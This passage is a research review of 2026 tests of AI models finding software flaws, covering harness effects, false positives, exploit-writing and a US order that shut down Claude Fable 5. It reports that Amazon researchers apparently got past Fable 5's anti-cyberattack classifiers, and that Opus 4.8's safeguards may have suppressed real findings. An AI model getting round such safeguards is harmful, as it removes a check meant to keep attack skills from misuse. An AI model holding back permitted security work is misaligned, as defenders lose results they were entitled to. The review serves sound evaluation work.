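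The OpenBSD flaw is much harder to see. The code compares numbers that eventually wrap around to zero, like the mileage counter in an old car, and it fails only when several unlikely conditions coincide. Fort graded the answers from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, explained the whole flaw and proposed essentially the fix that OpenBSD adopted. Moonshot's Kimi K2 got an A- for a partial account. Some of the middle grades look generous. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, got a B+ for identifying how the program would crash, although it identified none of the conditions that lead to the crash. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, described the OpenBSD code as "robust to such scenarios" and got the F.

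| What the model received | Models | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function, with hints | Eight, mostly open-weight | All eight found it | One full account; the others partial or wrong |
| The file, which the model divided up | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| The file, which the model divided up | GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
| The whole file | Five public models | No full account in 40 runs | No full account in 40 runs |
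| The function, without hints | The same five | No full account in 40 runs, but many partial ones | Three full accounts in 40 runs, and many partial ones |

None of Semgrep's 80 whole-file runs produced a fully correct answer, but 21 mentioned the right function. Three gave it as the main finding, and the other 18 put something else first. Opus 4.6 did the latter in seven of its eight FreeBSD runs, starting with a wrong answer and then correcting itself. A person who read those answers to the end would have known where to look. The marking was also strict. Full marks on FreeBSD required details of how far the copied data could overrun its buffer, which no model supplied even when given only the function.

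On OpenBSD, by contrast, strict marking does not explain the failures, because Opus 4.6 blamed the wrong function in all eight whole-file runs. Vidoc Security used the same model and found the same flaw in three runs out of three. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference, because if the two set-ups had been equally good, there would have been only a 1 in 165 chance that all three successes in the eleven runs were Vidoc Security's.

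A better explanation is that Vidoc Security's method made the model examine every part of the file in turn, whereas a model given the whole file at once can settle on the first suspicious code it finds. Semgrep's second round also supports this explanation. Given only the vulnerable function, Opus 4.6 stated at least two of the flaw's three components in all eight runs.

This is good evidence for Fort's main argument, that the harness matters a great deal. But the model was Opus 4.6, one of the strongest publicly available at the time, so the result doesn't show that the same harness would enable a small model to succeed.

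GPT-5.4 does not fit the pattern. It missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc Security's runs, although it stated two of the three components in six of Semgrep's eight single-function runs. Neither company's results explain why. Three runs are also very few, because a model that succeeds half the time will succeed in all three about one time in eight.

### Botan, FFmpeg and wolfSSL

Vidoc Security was the only one of the three companies to test other flaws from Anthropic's announcement. Both of its models found the flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three runs. Botan could accept a forged certificate (a digital document used to verify the identity of a website or person) as trusted if it shared certain identifying details with a genuine one. This result deserves more attention than the FreeBSD one because the Botan flaw is an error in deciding which certificates to trust.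 It causes no crash, so a model has to understand what the code is for to notice it.

Neither model fully reproduced the other two flaws. In FFmpeg, both models flagged the right general area but did not identify the cause. In wolfSSL, another cryptography library, the best run found the right place and detected a missing check, but it misidentified the rule the code broke and so predicted the wrong consequence. A maintainer who received that report might have fixed a minor problem and left the serious one in place.

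Across five flaws and two models, Vidoc Security recorded five exact reproductions, four partial ones and one failure. Calling these "much the same results" is generous, particularly since outsiders had the most information about the flaws Anthropic published as examples.

The cost stayed below $30 per file. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD averaged less than $20 each, so searching with public models would not necessarily have been cheaper, despite their lower price per token.

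### How much it helps to point at the right code

Semgrep objects that Fort had already isolated the vulnerable code for the models. Semgrep's own results are the best support for this objection, because only the amount of code changed between tests of the same models on the same flaws. When GPT-5.4 had the whole file, it named the faulty FreeBSD function as its main finding in two of eight runs. With the function alone, it identified the nature of the flaw in all eight. Opus 4.6 improved even more on the OpenBSD flaw.

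Going from a whole program to one file narrows the search even more. The FreeBSD kernel has about 7.5 million lines of code and the file with the flaw has 1,653, so anyone who gives a model only that file has already ruled out more than 99.9 per cent of the kernel.

Even when given the right function, models sometimes missed the flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight single-function runs. In one run, DeepSeek R1 mentioned every component of the flaw but then concluded that the code was safe. Fort gave hints for the OpenBSD flaw, and only one model in eight fully explained it. Semgrep therefore overstates the effect of such hints when it suggests that models given them reliably find a flaw.

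Fort concedes that the scores are an upper limit on what these models would achieve in an unaided search. However, Fort argues that a well-designed harness narrows down the code, as AISLE's and Anthropic's systems both do, so a model in real use would eventually receive the same function. That is a fair point, but the model would also receive thousands of functions without flaws, and the harness would have to supply a hint relevant to the flaw.

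Later in April, Fort tried to answer the objection with a new test in *System Over Model*. Six models, three of them open-weight, received the whole FreeBSD file without being told which function to examine. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. GPT-OSS-120b found it every time, while Qwen3 32B, which had found it easily in the isolated function, did so in one of three runs.

These results are much better than Semgrep's for the same flaw, even though Fort's models were mostly smaller and cheaper. The harness is again the likely reason, since it included written guidance on common memory errors and several rounds of checking. Public models can therefore find the FreeBSD flaw without anyone isolating the function for them. The write-up reports no such result for the OpenBSD flaw, which the models had struggled with even when given the function and a hint.

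### Whether the models already knew the answers

The FreeBSD Project disclosed the flaw on 26 March, before any of the tests, in *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss* (2026), which credited Nicholas Carlini, "using Claude, Anthropic". Anthropic published a full explanation on 7 April. A model exposed to either document could have repeated the answer without analysing the code. Carlini and colleagues give this as a reason to test models on zero-days, since it is hard to tell skill from memory when a flaw is already known.

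Memory is unlikely to explain these results, at least for the models whose training dates are known. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025, almost seven months before the advisory. DeepSeek R1 first came out in January 2025. Fort's models had no tools in the first test, so they could not look anything up either.

Vidoc Security ran the models inside a coding tool and does not say whether they could reach the internet. But if they had looked up the published answers, GPT-5.4 would hardly have missed the OpenBSD flaw three times, and both models would probably have done better on the FFmpeg flaw, which Anthropic had explained in just as much detail.

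The people who ran the tests are a more plausible source of leaks. They knew the answers when they chose the files, wrote the hints and decided which replies were close enough. In Semgrep's essay *Mythos* (2026), the company's founder recalls that after the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, many vendors rushed to show that their tools could find it too. The founder argues that such a demonstration means little unless the vendor also shows how many false positives the tool produces and whether the method works on other flaws.

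### False positives

A reader, Chase Brower, raised the first of these points almost immediately, after giving GPT-OSS-20b the corrected version of the FreeBSD function. The model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a very fair test and on 9 April published a larger version, in which six models examined the flawed function and the corrected one three times each.

| Model | Found the flaw in the original | Recognised the corrected code as safe |
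|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they still reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. The most common argument for this was that an attacker could bypass the new check with a negative length, but FreeBSD stores the length as a type of number that cannot be negative.

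This weakens the "eight out of eight" result. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 gave the same verdict whether or not the flaw was present. Their explanations of the original flaw were mostly accurate, but a user could not tell from their "yes" whether this function was safe.

Fort's original tests included a different check for false alarms, a short program that appears to let a stranger tamper with a database but actually discards the stranger's input. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 passed, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most of the GPT-5.4 family did not. This is thin evidence for Fort's view that small models can beat large ones. The program comes from a well-known set of exercises that is almost certainly in large models' training data, Fort first ran the test in May 2025, and Opus 4.6 now passes it. GPT-OSS-120b, which did best on both FreeBSD and OpenBSD among the models Fort tested, failed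 this test.

Checking false positives takes a lot of time. If a program has 10,000 functions and five are flawed, a model that catches all five but also flags 10 per cent of the sound functions produces about 1,000 reports. At half an hour per report, finding the five real flaws takes about 500 hours. For half of the reports to be real, the model would have to flag no more than about one in 2,000 sound functions.

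Fort's rate of 12 in 18 doesn't belong in this calculation, because a model is far more likely to wrongly flag a function that contained a serious flaw a few weeks earlier, and still looks almost the same, than an ordinary one. But other researchers have also found that models flag sound code. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a multi-model system that caught all 132 flawed samples in an artificial test set. For one type of flaw, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it, the system also flagged 90 per cent of the sound samples. It recognised the risky operation but gave too little weight to the check that made it safe. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), which tested detectors on large, current software projects, also found that a high share of their reports were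 false.

Fort responds that the harness should catch these mistakes. In the file-level test, where the models checked each finding several times, they wrongly reported the FreeBSD flaw in only one of 18 runs on the corrected file. GPT-OSS-20b went from three false alarms in three runs to none. It also now missed the real flaw in one run out of three. The extra checking may be the cause, but the model also had far more code to read. The count of one in 18 covers only reports of the FreeBSD flaw, so the models may have raised other false alarms about the same file. When Fort scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, hundreds of reports survived the checks, and AISLE closely reviewed only the top 30 or 40.

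An outsider's attempt to repeat the work gives a better idea of how many false reports remain. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* ran Fort's published tool on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Gemma 4 31B produced 30 reports that passed the tool's checks. clearbluejar, who sells a course on this kind of work, read all 30 and found one real defect, which was not the flaw Anthropic had published. GPT-OSS-20b produced 21 reports, none of which described the published flaw.

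The two models missed the flaw at first, but on further runs Gemma 4 31B spotted it 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20b confirmed it 11 times out of 14. Repeated runs can therefore often find a flaw that one run misses, and they cost little with models this cheap. However, each run can also add new false positives. clearbluejar added another stage of checking, which cut the 30 reports to five, but a person still had to read those.

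Mythos Preview appears to do far better than the public models, though the findings that outside reviewers checked, and confirmed about nine times in ten, had already been tested and filtered by the model itself. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that nobody outside Anthropic knows how many false alarms it produced before filtering. A fair comparison would need Mythos Preview and a public model to search the same code in the same harness, which none of the April tests did.

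Mythos's advantage may not hold for every kind of flaw, either. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* reports that an open-weight model found more of the flaws that let one user reach another user's data than Mythos did, and raised proportionally fewer false alarms, although Semgrep scored the two models differently.

### Exploits

None of the three companies tried to build a working exploit, and exploits were Anthropic's main reason for withholding the model. Vidoc Security says its results do not show that public models are equally skilled at building them. Fort did ask the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and they gave sensible answers, but his question included which of the operating system's defences were missing. He then described a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome. None of the models found the same solution.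 Several proposed others, but nobody tested them, so they may not work.

Fort accepts that Mythos Preview may be well ahead at building exploits but argues that this matters less for defence, since a company securing its own software mostly needs to find, judge and fix flaws. Fort is partly right, but finding a flaw and exploiting it are less separate than this suggests. Semgrep's founder points out that a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so a model that can build exploits can also rule out its own false positives. The founder considers exploit-building the biggest advance in Mythos Preview and supports restricting access for now.

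The FreeBSD flaw is an example. Carlini and colleagues write that, from the source code alone, they might have assumed that a standard defence would stop an attacker. The defence did not apply, which they learned only when the model tried to exploit the flaw. A defender with a weaker model might have found the same flaw and given it a low priority.

Stronger evidence for public models comes from outside the three tests. Calif's *MAD Bugs* reports that Claude wrote a working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw on 29 March, three days after the advisory and nine days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The work took about eight hours, and the person in charge was away from the keyboard for much of that time. Carlini and colleagues, apparently referring to the same work, say the model was Opus 4.6 and needed human guidance, whereas Mythos Preview found and exploited the flaw without any.

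Calif's result means that an attacker with a public model could have used the published advisory to attack machines that had not yet installed the fix. It is weaker evidence about harder targets, because the usual defences happened not to protect this part of FreeBSD. Opus 4.6, for example, had almost always failed to build exploits for Firefox.

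## Open-weight models searching for flaws on their own

In the April reproductions, people who already knew about the flaw chose the file or function for the model. In the spring and summer of 2026, several researchers set a harder task by giving open-weight models a whole program or system and having them find the flaw themselves. Most of these tests involved the GLM models from Z.ai.

### Flaws that nobody had published

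*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 24 April 2026) compared models on ten scenarios using real, unpublished flaws that Lebovic's team had found, including one that allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. A model got full marks only if it both found and exploited the flaw without help, within a limit of 5 million or 25 million tokens. GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 but worse than the newer closed models Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A small Qwen model from Alibaba, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, also regularly beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios.

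Lebovic was answering a White House memorandum from the day before, which said that Chinese models trained on the output of American ones only appear to match them, and only on selected benchmarks. Private flaws are a good way to test this, because a model can't have memorised the answers and its developer can't have prepared it for them. However, keeping the flaws private also means that outsiders can't inspect Lebovic's scenarios.

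A bigger weakness is that Lebovic seems to have run each model only once per scenario and budget. If two equally good models each had an even chance of solving any scenario, their totals after one run on each of ten scenarios would differ by two or more about half the time. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) ran 24 combinations of model and harness twice on the same code. For each combination, an average run found only 68 to 91 per cent of the flaws that its two runs found together. Single runs are still common because long searches are expensive. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark that allows up to 24 hours for many of its tasks, gives each model one trial per task.

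Four days later, Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, reported that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1 on the same scenarios, but that the two matched Opus 4.7 when Lebovic took the better of their results in each scenario. Luck may also explain part of this result, because two attempts succeed more often than one even if the same model makes both. If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, two attempts have a 75 per cent chance. To show that DeepSeek's different approach made the difference, Lebovic would have to compare the pair with two runs of GLM-5.1. The argument from cost is better, because anyone who can afford a full run of the closed Opus 4.7, at $129.24, can afford many runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $3.57 each.

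In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, Provos (2026) looked for flaws that nobody knew about, whereas Lebovic knew what the models were supposed to find. Niels Provos, who added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998, first reproduced that flaw with Anthropic's public models and some guidance. Models running in his harness, IronCurtain, then found unreported flaws in four widely used open-source projects. APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, later republished the study.

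GLM-5.1 made one of these finds, an 18-year-old memory flaw in a library that many internet-facing systems use, and wrote a test that confirmed it. Five runs of GLM-5.1 averaged 27 million tokens each, compared with roughly 10 million for Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because GLM-5.1 is cheap per token, Provos puts its cost per run in the same range as Sonnet's, which was $30, compared with $150 for Opus.

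This is much better evidence that an open-weight model can find a serious flaw in real software than any of the April reproductions. Nobody knew about the flaw, so nobody could have given the model a hint. But Provos does not report how many programs GLM-5.1 searched without success, so his result doesn't show how often the model succeeds. He also needed help from a stronger model, Opus 4.7, when he analysed how severe the flaw was. He is withholding the names of the projects while their maintainers work on fixes, so other researchers can't yet try the same search with other models.

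Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports a weaker result for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM-5.1, solved none of Irregular's open-ended research targets, which are real systems. It inspected the source code, built its own tools and followed up odd behaviour, but none of this led to a result. Irregular still places the model's overall skill near that of Opus 4.6, as AISI did on its narrow tasks, but with lower reliability. It thinks GLM-5.2's main weakness is sustaining a long chain of dependent steps. A harness can partly make up for this by storing notes and restarting the model, which may partly explain why Provos got further with an older version. Irregular's targets were also different and may have been harder.

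### Semgrep's test of GLM-5.2

The most widely reported result of the summer came from Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home*, published on 22 June 2026. Semgrep tested models on one type of flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a record. Because the flaw is a missing check, no line of the code looks dangerous. A library's website would have this flaw if any member could read another member's loans by changing the number in the web address.

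The targets were real open-source applications with a known set of flaws. Semgrep scored each model with F1, which combines precision (the share of its reports that are right) and recall (the share of real flaws it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Flagging everything doesn't help a model, because wrong reports lower its score. A model that finds 60 per cent of the flaws but is right in only 30 per cent of its reports scores 40 per cent.

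GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent, at about $0.17 per flaw found. Semgrep compared this with 32 per cent for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but that figure is not in its results table, where Claude Code scored 37 per cent with Opus 4.6 and 28 per cent with both Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The 32 per cent is roughly the average of these scores. GLM-5.2 was therefore two points ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and 11 points ahead of it with the newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 20 per cent. The other four open-weight models scored between 17 and 23 per cent, so Semgrep concluded only that one open-weight model had caught up on this task.

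Semgrep also warned that this was "one task, one dataset, one run", and a two-point lead in one run means very little. In August, Semgrep ran the newer GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark and reported that it matched Opus 4.8, which GLM-5.2 had appeared to beat in June. Either the scores had changed between runs or Semgrep was comparing different set-ups.

Some press coverage left out the caveats. SecureWorld wrote in the headline of its *Alert* that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos" at finding bugs. Semgrep's title suggests the same, but its June table includes no Mythos model.

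The security company Hacktron ran a similar test with better controls. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini put each of eight models in the company's own harness and counted how many of 15 flaws it found in Fider, a web application for collecting user feedback. Fider's maintainers had fixed all 15 after the models' stated training cutoffs, so the models should not have seen the fixes, and they had no internet access during the test. GPT-5.5 found 11 flaws, DeepSeek V4 found 8, GLM-5.2 found 7 and Opus 4.8 found 6.

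Opus 4.8 also did poorly here, and worse than the older Sonnet 4.6. Pedhapati and colleagues suspect that its safeguards interfered, or that it dismissed real findings after further reasoning. If safeguards are the reason, GLM-5.2's better result reflects what the public can get out of the two models rather than how skilled they are.

The open-weight models also missed one of the worst flaws, which let a stranger take over an account without logging in. Only GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found it. Like Lebovic's and Semgrep's results, these results appear to come from single runs, and the comparison does not count false positives.

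### Whether the harness matters more than the model

Semgrep also concluded from its benchmark that "the harness still matters more than the model". Provos goes further and calls finding flaws "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem". If they are right, restricting access to the strongest models would achieve little, because anyone could build a good harness around a weaker one.

After the Mythos announcement, Vincenzo Iozzo reached a more mixed conclusion in *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*. He tested models in Claude Code and then in a different harness. The open-weight models trailed Opus on the harder targets, but a good harness closed most of the gap. The exception was GLM-5.1, which matched Opus throughout. It has the same base model as GLM-5 but differs in its post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after its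 initial training on text. Iozzo therefore considers post-training more important than the model's architecture. The result is evidence that the model matters as well as the harness, since a better harness can't explain why GLM-5.1 did better than GLM-5.

To find out whether the harness matters more than the model, a researcher would have to run every combination of several models and harnesses on the same code with the same budget, and repeat each run. None of the spring and summer tests did all of this. Provos says that only the model changed when he switched to GLM-5.1, but he also switched to a different library, so his results can't show whether Opus 4.6 would have found the same flaw. Semgrep put only closed models in its own harness, so its results don't show how much that harness would help GLM-5.2. The harness also does much of the search itself by picking out the relevant parts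 of the program and pointing the model to them. Semgrep and Hacktron both sell products built around their harnesses.

The table compares each model in a simpler and a more elaborate set-up. For Semgrep and Hacktron, the simpler set-up is a general coding tool. Galea Curmi and Wilde changed only the instructions, from a few lines to a detailed guide.

| Test and measure | Model | Simpler set-up | More elaborate set-up |
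|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, F1 score | GPT-5.5 | 20% | 61% |
| Semgrep, F1 score | Opus 4.8 | 28% | 53% |
| Hacktron, score weighted by severity | GPT-5.5 | 49% | 89% |
| Hacktron, score weighted by severity | Opus 4.8 | 43% | 46% |
| Galea Curmi and Wilde, flaws per run | GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 |
| Galea Curmi and Wilde, flaws per run | Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 |
| Galea Curmi and Wilde, flaws per run | GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 |
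| Galea Curmi and Wilde, flaws per run | Gemma 4 31B | 13 | 21 |

The effect of the harness varies widely. Opus 4.8 gained 25 points from Semgrep's harness and three from Hacktron's. The choice of model can matter just as much. Within Hacktron's harness, scores ranged from 20 per cent for the open-weight MiniMax M3 to 89 per cent for GPT-5.5.

The October study by Galea Curmi and Wilde is the most useful for this question because it includes open-weight models in both set-ups, with two runs of each. The models searched about 150 files of a real program whose flaws were not public at the time. With minimal instructions, GPT-5.5 found 49.5 more flaws per run than GLM-5.1. With detailed instructions, the difference was 15, so better instructions alone closed about 70 per cent of the gap. This is consistent with Iozzo's finding.

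Along with this improvement, the share of GLM-5.1's reports that reviewers rejected or could not confirm rose from 13 to 28 per cent, and the cost of a run rose from about $13 to $71. When the researchers gave GLM-5.1 a map of how the program's parts connect as well as the detailed instructions, its average fell from 71.5 flaws to 42. The two models also ran in different coding tools, which may explain part of the remaining gap between them. The weakest model need not gain the most from detailed instructions. Gemma 4 31B, the smallest of the four, found only eight more flaws with them.

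A good harness has not been enough on harder targets. In November, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could find flaws in 12 core components of Windows. The models had to work from the compiled programs because Microsoft does not publish the source code. All had the same analysis tools and a budget of 3 million output tokens per component, with one run each.

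| Model | Type | Flaws found | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | 116 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 56 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 25 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | 19 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 15 | $165 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 13 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed, low-cost | 4 | $23 |

The open-weight models found flaws that Microsoft had missed. DeepSeek found 19 flaws, 13 of which still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one it had searched. Eleven of the flaws found by Kimi K3 and five found by GLM-5.3 also crashed the later version. But GPT-6 Sol found six times as many flaws as the best open-weight model. The harness probably doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-6 Sol and all three open-weight models ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Codex may suit OpenAI's own models better, but GPT-6 Luna is also an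 OpenAI model and came last.

Longer runs might not have helped the open-weight models much. In the last third of the budget, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found only two more flaws, while GPT-6 Sol found 43 more. Many separate runs of a model as cheap as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash might do better, but Kim and colleagues did not test that.

GPT-6 Sol was the only model also tested with a weaker harness. Without the main tool for reading compiled code, and with a budget of 2 million tokens per component, it found 23 flaws instead of an average of 70. It still found more than any open-weight model did with the tool and a larger budget.

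GLM-5.3's record suggests why. Across all the models, the flaws in the main test lay in 154 functions. GLM-5.3 looked at 113 of them, more than Opus 5 did, but reported flaws in only 13, while Opus 5 reported flaws in 52. GLM-5.3 also ran nearly as many experiments as GPT-6 Sol but caused less than a fifth as many crashes. A harness that guided GLM-5.3 to the right code would therefore have helped little, because it already reached most of that code without one.

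## The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Until June 2026, it was mainly researchers and companies who disputed what public models could do. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. Anthropic argued that ordinary public models could do everything that had alarmed the government, although it had earlier withheld Mythos Preview because it was so far ahead of other models.

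### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strict safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, to replace Mythos Preview.

Fable 5's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems meant to detect signs of misuse. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. The classifiers also covered biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and in total they intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic reported that, in its tests of offensive cyber skill, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, although nobody tried to get around them.

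The public therefore had a model about as skilled as Mythos Preview, or slightly more so, and only its safeguards kept people from using that skill for attacks. A jailbreak is a way past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks, but it hoped to make them so slow and expensive to find that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

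### Three days from launch to shutdown

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

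Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give access to either model to any foreign national, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees.

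Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for all customers. By about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable 5. The vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 too, although the report that prompted the order was about a way to bypass safeguards that Mythos 5 did not have.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave a fuller account the next day, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the barrier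 between Fable 5 and the full cyber skills of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak.

The news outlet Semafor reported that another motive for the order was the White House's suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Tom's Hardware also cited this motive. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned the suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

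The government did not restrict other companies' models in the same way. An official told Axios that those models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. If this is right, it partly answers the objection that other models could produce the same findings. When someone gets past the safeguards on a more capable model, there is reason to worry about those safeguards even if the person obtains only what other models could provide.

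Some observers suspected that the government issued the order out of a grudge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

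### Anthropic's objections

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no company can prevent every jailbreak, so a standard of withdrawing models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases.

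Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The letter gave no details of the security concern. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times beforehand and that nobody had objected.

Anthropic later addressed the worry about its classifiers more directly. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it explained that it had deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a wide safety margin around the dangerous ones. In its view, Amazon's researchers had bypassed the classifiers only within that margin. This is plausible, but it depends on what else the same technique could have unlocked.

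### What the security researchers said

Katie Moussouris runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of vulnerabilities, and sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees. Anthropic had shown her the report privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used code with published vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted new ones. In her view, the model had done defensive work of the kind security teams do every day. She argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

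People familiar with Amazon's concerns put them slightly differently in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), saying the company was worried that Fable 5 could write proofs of concept. Anthropic confirmed that the model had written code to demonstrate an exploit for one of the vulnerabilities. Both descriptions can be true, because defenders use such demonstrations to confirm and fix flaws, while attackers can use them as a starting point.

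Anthropic showed Moussouris the report, so her account is not fully independent. But Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also said the findings did not look unique to Anthropic's models.

More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report, so their signatures are weak evidence about its contents. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", a bolder claim than Anthropic made. That claim is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's clear lead over GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench.

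### Whether other models could do the same

Anthropic claimed only that other models could reproduce the findings in Amazon's report. It did not claim that they were as good at vulnerability research as the model behind Fable 5, and it still described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

To show that other models could reproduce the findings, a tester, preferably one with no stake in the result, would have to give each of them the same code, help and number of attempts, then mark the answers by the same rules. Settling whether the jailbreak was dangerous would require a separate test, in which someone tries the jailbreak on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and other public models cannot, such as building difficult exploits. If Fable 5 still refused or failed, the jailbreak would have added little to what the public already had.

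Anthropic supplied part of this evidence on 30 June, when it reported its own tests of less capable models:

| Finding in Amazon's report | Models that could reproduce it, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Identifying the vulnerabilities | "Many" models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
| Demonstrating how to exploit one of them | All those tested, including Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

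Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model from 2025. If it could write the demonstration, the task was easy, which supports Anthropic's claim about the report. But a task that easy can't show how the models compare on harder work.

Anthropic was testing its own defence, and it gave no success rates or numbers of attempts. It wrote that the technique had not exposed any skill unique to Mythos, but gave no results from trying it on harder tasks. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them, and Anthropic says the CAISI researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. This is useful evidence about how hard Fable 5 was to jailbreak, but it comes only from Anthropic's account and doesn't compare Fable 5 with other models.

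On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked the Commerce Department for the missing comparison, with an answer due by 26 June. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one model and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had it. They also asked whether the department had tested all models by the same standard and, if so, for the results. Anthropic's list of models is still the closest thing to such a comparison that either side is known to have published.

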